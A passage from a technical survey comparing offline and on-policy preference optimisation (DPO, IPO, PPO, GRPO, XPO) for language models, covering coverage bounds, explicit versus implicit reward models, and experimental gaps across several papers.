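| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

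For an offline learner, the coverage coefficient in the first row applies to every label. With all five batches drawn from the initial policy, it would reach a distance of 0.89 and need about 316 batches to reach 0.11. With sampling from the current policy, coverage is nearly perfect by round 5, and batch size limits further progress.

### C/ε² against C ln(1/ε)

C now stands for the coverage coefficient at distance R. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² samples to bring the weights within ε of θ*. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε² samples, up to further logarithmic factors.

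With on-policy sampling, the 1/ε² factor remains but no longer multiplies C. If C is one million, R = 7 and ε = 0.01, then ignoring constants, the offline method needs 10 billion pairs. The on-policy method needs about 6.6 million, which is the value of C ln(R/ε), the larger term; R²/ε² is 490,000. Both methods still need C pairs at the start, before any round can improve on the initial policy.

The assumptions behind the upper bound are demanding:

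- The policy class contains π*, and the features vary in every direction under π*.
- The labels follow the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. If a flawed reward model supplies them, the policy converges to that model's preferences instead.
- Coverage doesn't worsen too abruptly with distance from the target.
- Each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to C.

Taken literally, the constants put that threshold above 10 billion pairs per round for 1,000 features and βR = 1, even if coverage is already perfect. The lower bound for offline learning is also a worst case, built from a deliberately unfavourable initial policy. The analysis is better evidence that coverage can improve by itself during ordinary on-policy training than it is of how many labels a real model would save.

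Kim and colleagues also show that, under a stronger assumption about how coverage grows with distance, batches can shrink after the first round as long as the last batch is large. They suggest that labels are most valuable early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the policy needs precision.

### A designed dataset that needs two rounds

The offline lower bound applies to pairs sampled from the initial policy, not to every fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues exploit this with a sampler that takes half its data from the current policy and half from a distribution fixed before training. They choose the fixed distribution by G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that picks data points to minimise the worst-case variance of the predictions.

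The fixed half ensures that the first round's estimate is reasonable in every feature direction, so the resulting policy covers π* well. The second round samples from that policy. Two rounds with about dR²/ε² pairs each are enough, however well or poorly the initial policy covers π*.

The design is far from practical for text. It requires a separate calculation for each prompt over every possible response, including many that no language model would write, and annotators would then have to compare them. The paper's experiments don't include this sampler, but the result shows that a fixed dataset can supply much of what on-policy sampling provides if its designer is free to choose any responses.

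### What happened over several rounds

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR, using a Pythia model of about 1 billion parameters and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as annotator. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, while the offline baseline made five passes through the data from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy win rate improved strongly over the rounds, while the baseline levelled off early and declined after its first pass. Both methods made the same number of passes, but the on-policy runs saw five times as many distinct labelled pairs, so some of the difference may come from having more data rather than more relevant data.

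The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as annotator. It also tested methods that learn directly from the reward model's scores. Preference distillation replaces each sampled label with the probability that the reward model implies. REBEL fits differences in implicit reward to differences in the score, and uses the latest policy as its reference in each round. RDRC, the paper's modification, reduces REBEL's target by part of what the policy has already learned. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%.

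| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | not run |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | not run |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| RDRC | not reported | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

The offline figures come from three passes through the data for DPO and preference distillation, and five for REBEL. On-policy DPO finished 4.2 points ahead of offline DPO. REBEL's decline after round 3 fits the argument against resetting the reference, but it is less than a point and the paper gives no measure of variation. On the six other benchmarks, offline DPO beat the final round of on-policy DPO on TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%), ARC (65.6% against 64.5%) and, by only 0.01 points, MMLU. It was slightly behind on the other three.

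Kim and colleagues prove that distillation can also learn faster than DPO, with an error that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, because a score contains more information than a single random label. The error can't fall below the reward model's own error.

### What the base model almost never writes

Fresh samples help only with responses that the policy actually generates. If the policy gives an excellent response a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. The response then gets no label, and the updates won't systematically raise its probability unless it shares features with a response that was sampled.

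Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, turn this into a lower bound with only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in its first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best attainable J by at least 1/8. That is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Iterative and offline DPO fail on the same construction, and Xie and colleagues say that PPO fails for the same reason.

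How much this matters depends on β. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy can make no response more than about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion then stays below 1 in 45,000, so missing it has almost no effect. Rare responses become important when β is small enough, relative to the rewards, for the optimal policy to give them substantial probability.

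Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of labels from the number of responses that the learner has to generate. Their Theorem 2.1 covers every algorithm that finds responses by sampling from policies in a linear softmax class. With rewards on a scale of 1, such an algorithm must either get labels on a constant fraction of all possible responses or generate at least about

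min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C)

responses, where C is the largest ratio π*/π_ref that the problem allows.

The proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among many. A learner can sample from the reference policy until that response appears, which takes about C draws. It can also try different weights θ to find a policy that favours the response, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. On-policy training does not avoid this, because the theorem holds even when the learner can sample from any policy in the class.

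### Deliberate exploration

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, changes both the data and the loss. Each new pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The loss becomes

DPO loss on all pairs so far + α Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum runs over the reference policy's responses ỹ and α is positive. Minimising the added term makes those responses less likely and moves probability to others. DPO-COV, the pessimistic method in the previous section, adds a term of the same form with the opposite sign, to keep probability on familiar responses.

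The term can also be read as optimism. Because the implicit reward is measured relative to the best attainable J, a low implicit reward on ordinary responses amounts to a guess that a much better response exists. When the data compare only A with B, the term favours the fits that put the most probability on C. The policy will then write C, and annotators can compare it with A. If C has a true reward of −5, they will reject it 99.8% of the time and the next fit will correct the mistake. If its true reward is 2, they will prefer it 73% of the time.

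With this bonus, the number of pairs needed to come within ε of the best J is proportional to C_cov/ε², apart from factors that depend on policy class size and reward range. C_cov is the coverage coefficient of the best sampling distribution, not that of the reference policy. In a problem with two responses, C_cov is at most 2 because a uniform distribution covers both, and the exponential dependence on 1/β disappears. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants that lack an exploration bonus, using significantly less preference data.

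The guarantee assumes that the learner minimises the new loss exactly. The added term makes the loss non-convex even for linear softmax policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. XPO may therefore reduce the number of labels needed without reducing computation, which is consistent with Foster and colleagues' lower bound.

Foster and colleagues offer a different algorithm, SpannerSampling, which generates many responses to try to reduce the number of labels it needs. It draws many pairs from the reference policy but gets rewards only for those whose features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. It then fits a reward, ignores its predictions in directions with too little data, and samples from the resulting policy by drawing reference responses and accepting or rejecting each one. The number of labels grows with d² and doesn't depend on C, while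 the number of generated responses grows in proportion to C.

This computation continues after training, because each response from the final policy can take about C draws from the base model. A method could avoid this computation by exploring only with ordinary policies from the class, as XPO does, but Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can in general be label-efficient and run in polynomial time. If the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form, exploring one token at a time can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens, which is often far better.

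All these results depend on reliable feedback on new responses. A proof checker or a human annotator is more likely to provide it than a reward model trained on the original pairs.

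## When a separate reward model trained on the same pairs does better

Online training with a reward model fitted to the original pairs often beats offline DPO trained on the same pairs, even though it adds no new human judgement. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, treat this as a puzzle. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, no computation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced it, so the reward model's scores can contain no more of that information than the pairs do.

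### Why the two routes should lead to the same policy

Under ideal conditions, Swamy and colleagues prove that the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Suppose that the explicit reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as DPO's policies, and that training finds the best fit to the pairs. Up to a constant for each prompt, that best fit is β log(π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π̂ is the policy that DPO would have found. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

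π_ref(y|x) × exp(log(π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) = π̂(y|x).

These probabilities already sum to 1, so the second stage of RLHF returns π̂.

The proof assumes exact optimisation in both stages and a policy class that contains π̂, but not good coverage or a large dataset. Misleading pairs affect both methods in the same way. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion in their coverage theorems because they bound the explicit reward but not the implicit one.

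### A gap that remains with the same data and loss

To see where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same pairs, but the reward model had one extra linear layer. For the online runs, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. They drew all the samples before training, so this is one round of iterative DPO. The number of training steps and all other settings matched the offline runs.

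With GPT-4o as the judge, the online runs had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about that size with smaller fractions of the dataset. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO more than a second offline pass did.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. One is that offline training controls the KL divergence poorly. They accept that this contributes, but the gap remained even though all their runs used the same form of regularisation. Another is that redundant samples may make the optimisation easier, even when the existing data already determine the solution. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online runs, and the win rate barely changed.

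The summarisation pairs came from many different policies, and a reward model might also make better use of such varied data. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset, with every response from the fine-tuned model and every label from GPT-4o. An online round still improved the offline DPO policy, but an online round that started from the fine-tuned model only matched offline DPO. The offline pairs already came from that starting policy, so part of the original gap was probably due to the source of the responses rather than the use of a reward model.

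The remaining explanation is that explicit reward models are better at judging new responses. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward and a version without the reference policy. The explicit model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, and the DPO reward was the least accurate. The ranking was the same when each model had to pick the best of many samples from a policy. These results support the explanation but don't show why the explicit model was ahead even on pairs from the same source as the training data.

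### Judging may be easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues argue that a separate reward model can do better because a good reward model can be a simpler function than a good policy. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction at every cell to produce one.

If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a few pairs may be enough to find a good, simple reward. RLHF then computes a policy from that reward without using more preference data. That policy is always optimal for some simple reward, and such policies make up only a small part of the policy class, whereas DPO has to search the whole class. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO restricted to this smaller set would find the same policy as RLHF, provided that the policy class can represent the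 optimum for the learned reward. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the reward model adds no information about preferences. It adds the assumption that the true reward is simple, and when that assumption is right, it can make up for missing data.

Three experiments bear on this account:

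- **Size of the reward model.** A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. Judging summaries therefore doesn't seem to need a large network.
- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, writing a summary should be about as simple as judging one. An online round raised the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
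- **Word overlap as the reward.** Here the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know every reference summary, and could then write them too. An online round gave no improvement, although a second offline pass gave a slight one.

The last two results fit the prediction that the gap disappears when judging is no easier than writing, but they also fit other explanations. A dataset covers far more of the possible two-word summaries than of the possible full-length ones, so poor coverage should matter less for the short ones. A reward model has no access to the reference summary for a prompt outside its training data, so its ROUGE-L labels were probably poor. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

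### What happens when one model is too limited

Shi and colleagues ask what each method can represent. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compare the resulting policies by their value of J.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and can be strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and can be strictly better |
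| No | No | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

A limited policy hurts DPO more because the policy that best fits the preferences may not be the one with the highest J. Take the three responses A, B and C with their usual reference probabilities and β = 0.5, but with rewards of 1, −1 and 5. Suppose the policy network can't distinguish B from C, so it can move probability between A and the other two, but B and C always keep their original ratio of 3:2.

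B and C have an average reward of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5 = 1.4, which is more than A's reward of 1, so the best available policy makes A less likely. RLHF finds this policy because its reward model has learned C's high reward. DPO instead fits how often A wins. A beats B 88% of the time and C only 2% of the time. Because B appears more often than C, A wins 54% of its comparisons overall, and DPO makes it more likely.

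| Policy | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| RLHF | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| DPO | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 1.17 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference policy. Sampling from the current policy doesn't help, because B and C still appear in a ratio of 3:2 and A still wins 54% of its comparisons. Shi and colleagues also give a numerical example in which online DPO falls short of RLHF even with a more sophisticated sampler, PILAF. This sampler mixes ordinary samples with pairs from two altered policies, one closer to the reference and one further away.

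DPO does better if the policy can distinguish B from C but the reward model can't. The reward model then scores A slightly above the other two, and RLHF produces the policy in the DPO row. DPO reaches the true optimum, which gives C a probability of 99.9% and has a J of 4.20. If neither model can distinguish B from C, both methods produce the policy in the DPO row.

Online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and RLHF on some problems where the policy and the reward model share the same limits. It trains on preferences between responses that the current policy generates, whereas RLHF fits its reward model before the policy changes.

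Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. These results agree with the theory, but RLHF used the true reward in the strong-reward runs, and developers never have access to that.

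### Why the policy has the harder function to learn

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to do worse than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to learn the value of every partial response as well as the reward.

Swamy and colleagues likewise point out that finding the optimal policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas a policy's token-level values can be computed just by taking a logarithm. DPO's formula turns a policy into a reward model, but the network still has to learn the solution to that problem from preference pairs.

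Shi and colleagues show how this can be a disadvantage in a task with two-token responses. Each token has d features, but the reward for the first token depends on only k of them, with k much smaller than d. A reward model for the first token therefore needs only k non-zero weights. The policy must also account for the likely reward from the second token, which in this task makes its target depend on many features instead of k.

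They measure error by the mean squared error in reward differences over the n pairs in the dataset. The explicit reward model's error is at most about √(k log d/n), up to logarithmic factors, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants and those factors, the first is smaller when

n < d²/(k log d).

With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the threshold is about 29,000 pairs.

| Pairs | Explicit reward model, at most about | DPO, at least about |
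|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.10 |
| 29,000 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

The theorem gives an upper limit for one method and a lower limit for the other, so it can separate them only below this threshold and doesn't show that DPO is better above it. Raising d to 10,000 moves the threshold to about 2.2 million pairs, while raising k to 50 at the original d lowers it to about 2,900.

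The range is narrower for J, where the shortfall is at most about (k log d/n)^(1/4) for RLHF and at least about d/n for DPO, each multiplied by a data-dependent factor. Without those factors, the threshold for d = 1,000 and k = 5 falls from 29,000 pairs to about 3,100.

The reward model's guarantee relies on a penalty that favours solutions with few non-zero weights, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't include. The separation disappears in a simpler model that treats the whole response as one action, because the reward and the policy then have the same optimal weights.

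In a small test with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. The explicit model did better than the implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, for both overall quality and safety labels. This agrees with the predicted direction but doesn't test the formula.

### How well implicit rewards judge unfamiliar wording

Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit reward model to responses unlike those in training. To find the cause, Razin and colleagues first tested the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the policy must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them.

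A policy's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy rarely produces a correct answer. A policy can provably give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy might still produce one only once in 45 million.

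One experiment tested this by training Pythia-1B to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles to invalid ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is widely believed to be hard. On new examples, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%, even though the policy behind the implicit reward never generated a valid cycle.

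This rules out the strong claim that a policy can't judge well until it can generate well. Swamy and colleagues make the weaker claim that a policy needs more data to learn, and near-perfect scores on one synthetic task aren't enough to confirm or refute it.

The cause that Razin and colleagues propose is that implicit rewards depend too heavily on the exact tokens. In an explicit model with fixed internal representations, a training step on one pair changes the reward of any other response in proportion to

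h · (h_w − h_l),

where h represents that response together with its prompt, and h_w and h_l represent the chosen and rejected ones. A response with a similar meaning usually has a similar representation, so its reward rises along with the chosen one's, even if the two have no words in common.

The change in an implicit reward also depends on whether the response's tokens match those seen in training. Suppose training covers only the one-word answers "Yes" and "No", and only the last layer can change. Training adjusts the vectors for those two tokens but not those for "Sure" and "Nope", so the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such unseen tokens remains at 50%, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised.

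An implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer responses. Words that could appear in the same place share a fixed total probability, so making one more likely can lower the reward of a synonym. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of agreement and four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases.

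| Responses | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy near 2% means the implicit reward ranked almost every paraphrased pair in the wrong order. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because ordinary preference data contain far more than eight responses. The theory assumes fixed representations, but all the parameters could change in these tests, so the effect doesn't depend on that assumption.

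A more realistic test used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. Explicit reward models were usually more accurate on the ordinary test set and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. Explicit models therefore have an advantage specifically on familiar kinds of content in new wording. Fresh samples from a policy often answer similar prompts in different words, which may be why labels from explicit models help there.

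### How much of the gap comes from the labeller

Iterative DPO adds both fresh samples and an explicit reward model to label them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* separates the effects of these additions by using either an explicit model or the policy's own implicit reward to choose the best and worst samples. The experiments used Pythia 2.8B and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. A larger "gold" reward model labelled the original pairs and judged the results. The explicit model started from the same checkpoint as offline DPO and trained on the same pairs. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt.

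The study also proposes a way to use the explicit model without fresh samples. Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) trains on the original pairs, but replaces each label with a target probability of

α + (1 − α)p̂,

where p̂ is the explicit model's estimate that the chosen response wins and α sets how much weight the original label keeps. These are soft labels, so each pair has a finite best margin when α is below 1.

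The win rates below average two comparisons, one with the fine-tuned starting model and one with the chosen responses.

| Method | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Offline DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, implicit labels | 66.8% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, explicit labels | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | 74.3% | not reported |

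Iterative DPO with explicit labels beats offline DPO by 9.4 points. When the policy labels its own samples, the gain falls to 3.5 points, so the explicit labeller accounts for the other 5.9. DP3O recovers about half of the 9.4-point gap without generating any new responses. The study calls its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, but this overstates the result because DP3O scores almost five points lower.

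The study states that all experiments used the same learning rate and batch size, but its appendix gives the explicit model a learning rate ten times higher than the policy's and a batch twice as large, which weakens the comparison. Both trained for one pass, so the implicit reward may be less accurate partly because the policy had learned less. The study also doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

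The gains from distillation are also smaller in other evaluations. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a similar method scored below DPO when both used offline training.

A further experiment with Pythia 1.4B suggests why the explicit model might generalise better. The study assigned the training labels at random, so a model could only memorise them. DPO did so almost perfectly in three passes, and its loss on correctly labelled pairs rose. The explicit model's loss stayed at chance level.

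The study attributes this to the size of the output layers, which have about 103 million parameters in the policy and about 2,000 in the reward model. Under the same training settings, DPO fits arbitrary labels much more easily than the reward model does, which is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' view that reward-model training favours simpler functions. The reward model might still be able to memorise the labels, since the network beneath its output layer has over a billion parameters.

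Explicit labels stop helping when the reward model is poor. The study flipped some of the original labels and repeated the comparison:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, explicit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round, falling from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. Each round trained the policy on a bad reward model's most extreme choices, while the offline methods used only the original responses.

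## How large the gap is in experiments

Measured gaps between offline and online training range from almost zero to more than 20 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from factors the experiments change other than the age of the responses.

### The same loss on old and new responses

Tang and colleagues compared offline and online IPO on four datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model and used it to relabel every pair. In the offline runs, they trained the policy directly on these labels. For the online runs, they trained a smaller preference model on the same relabelled pairs and used it to judge the policy's new responses. The policy and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each. They used the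 golden model to determine the win rates.

Both the online and offline policies over-optimised. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness.

Two features of the set-up favoured the offline runs. The offline labels came directly from the model that judged the results, and Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs while keeping the online settings fixed. However, the online runs had more data, using about 128,000 newly labelled pairs (32 per step for 4,000 steps).

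To test whether the extra data explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a fresh policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the online advantage disappeared, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the shuffled pairs came much closer to online training. Shuffling hurt performance only when there was a lot of it.

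The original and shuffled orders contain the same responses and labels, so neither wider coverage nor better labels can explain the difference in results. Shuffling breaks the match between each pair and the policy that trains on it. A policy near the start of training may get a pair that only a much later version would have generated.

Higher-quality responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policies to generate both responses in every pair and the golden model to label them. Offline training on this dataset improved only slightly on the starting model, even though far stronger policies had generated the responses. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model than when both came from later checkpoints.

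They also tested three explanations that have nothing to do with the choice of responses:

- **Classification accuracy.** Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%. The online policies still wrote better responses, and among the offline runs accuracy had little relation to win rate.
- **The contrastive loss.** Supervised training on the better response in each pair left a gap on two of the three datasets tested. With this loss, though, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so the order of the pairs seems to matter mainly when the loss also pushes responses down.
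- **Model size.** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

The models are small T5 models from 2024, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest. The shuffling test is less likely to be out of date because it isolates one cause.

### Complete PPO and DPO systems

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared whole methods, so the loss and the data changed together. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and scored its responses with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. Offline DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which keeps the same loss but trains on fresh responses labelled by a learned reward model, thus closed about three-fifths of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared PPO with offline DPO, PPO won 42%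 of the comparisons and lost 30%, with the rest tied.

The differences were much larger in programming, where test cases show whether a solution works. The table gives results for Code Llama 34B. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had been checked against public tests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
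|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

A model trained with offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset ended up writing meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO also did poorly, and a faulty reward model can't be the reason, since Xu and colleagues used test cases to label its pairs too. But its data weren't purely on-policy, because when the model failed to solve an APPS problem, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

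PPO's lead also depended heavily on tuning. On introductory APPS problems, the first version of PPO solved only 18.0%, fewer than iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3% and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. The paper reports no comparable tuning of DPO's components. Tuning mattered less in the dialogue experiment, since even the first version of PPO scored 0.706.

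The paper slightly overstates its results when it concludes that PPO is better in every case. On APPS, PPO did a little worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter model. On a safety dataset, iterative DPO gave safe answers at least as often as PPO, although its answers were much less helpful.

### From one fixed dataset to new responses at every step

Lanchantin and colleagues tested settings between offline and online training by varying s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. They also compared DPO with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline runs used responses this model had generated before training, so their data were on-policy at the first step.

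The problems for the maths runs came from the NuminaMath dataset, which has over 250,000 problems after filtering, and a program checked the final answers. Each DPO pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. If a problem's solutions were all correct or all wrong, the run skipped it. The table shows average accuracy over 50 sampled solutions per problem.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
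|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and a little under half on the NuminaMath test. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points on Math500 and at most 0.6 on NuminaMath, so the gaps on both tests are clear. On AMC23, the standard errors are 4 to 7 points, which is too large to rank the methods. None of these errors measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

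The open-ended runs used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B labelled the responses in every run. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measured the results with two different judges. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and scores for Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
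|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper's headings for two of these columns appear to be swapped. The labels here follow the form of its error estimates and a later table that repeats some of the same values.)

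The gap is much larger in instruction following than in maths. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO by 23.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Both methods used the same loss, reward model and β.

These gains didn't carry over to other tasks. Online DPO on the open-ended prompts lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A run trained on both kinds of task reached 57.3% on Math500 and a win rate of 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, so a single policy could keep most of the maths gain and all of the AlpacaEval 2 gain.

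### The loss or the age of the data

The two tables suggest that the age of the data matters and the loss does not. Online DPO and GRPO have similar scores, while offline DPO scores well below both. Further experiments on maths suggest the same. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one made little difference, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss didn't make much difference either. A supervised term on the chosen response also didn't help, and Lanchantin and colleagues think this is because the chosen responses weren't becoming much less likely.

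The maths results are weaker evidence than they look, because the reference policy also differed. Offline DPO kept the original model as its reference, with β = 0.1. Semi-online and online DPO replaced the reference whenever they refreshed the generator. At s = 1, the reference is always the current policy, so margins never build up. The loss then makes correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely, which is close to what GRPO does with a right-or-wrong reward.

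Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference in online maths training because, when they left it fixed, responses could become extremely short and accuracy fell. Offline DPO kept its reference fixed, so some of its shortfall in maths may come from that difference.

The open-ended experiment avoids this problem because every DPO run kept the original reference. Online DPO and GRPO differed more here, by up to 8 points, but neither was consistently ahead. GRPO did worse on AlpacaEval 2 and better on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Offline DPO did worse than both on every measure.

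The open-ended runs have a different weakness, since comparing them mixes the effects of the data's age and the number of different responses. A run of 1,500 steps with batches of 32 passes through the 1,000 prompts about 48 times. Offline DPO reuses the same responses on each pass, while online DPO generates new ones. Semi-online DPO at s = 10 also avoids reuse because it refreshes its generator about three times per pass. Lanchantin and colleagues selected each run's best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from repetition, but offline DPO still trains on fewer different responses.

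Tang and colleagues' shuffling test controls for this by keeping the number of different pairs the same, and a gap still appears on most datasets. Together, the two papers make a good case that the age of the data has its own effect. Both also find that somewhat outdated responses can still work. In maths, s = 100 worked as well as s = 1, but in the open-ended task it was unstable with the chosen settings, so how old the data can be depends on the task.

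### When the online loss matters more

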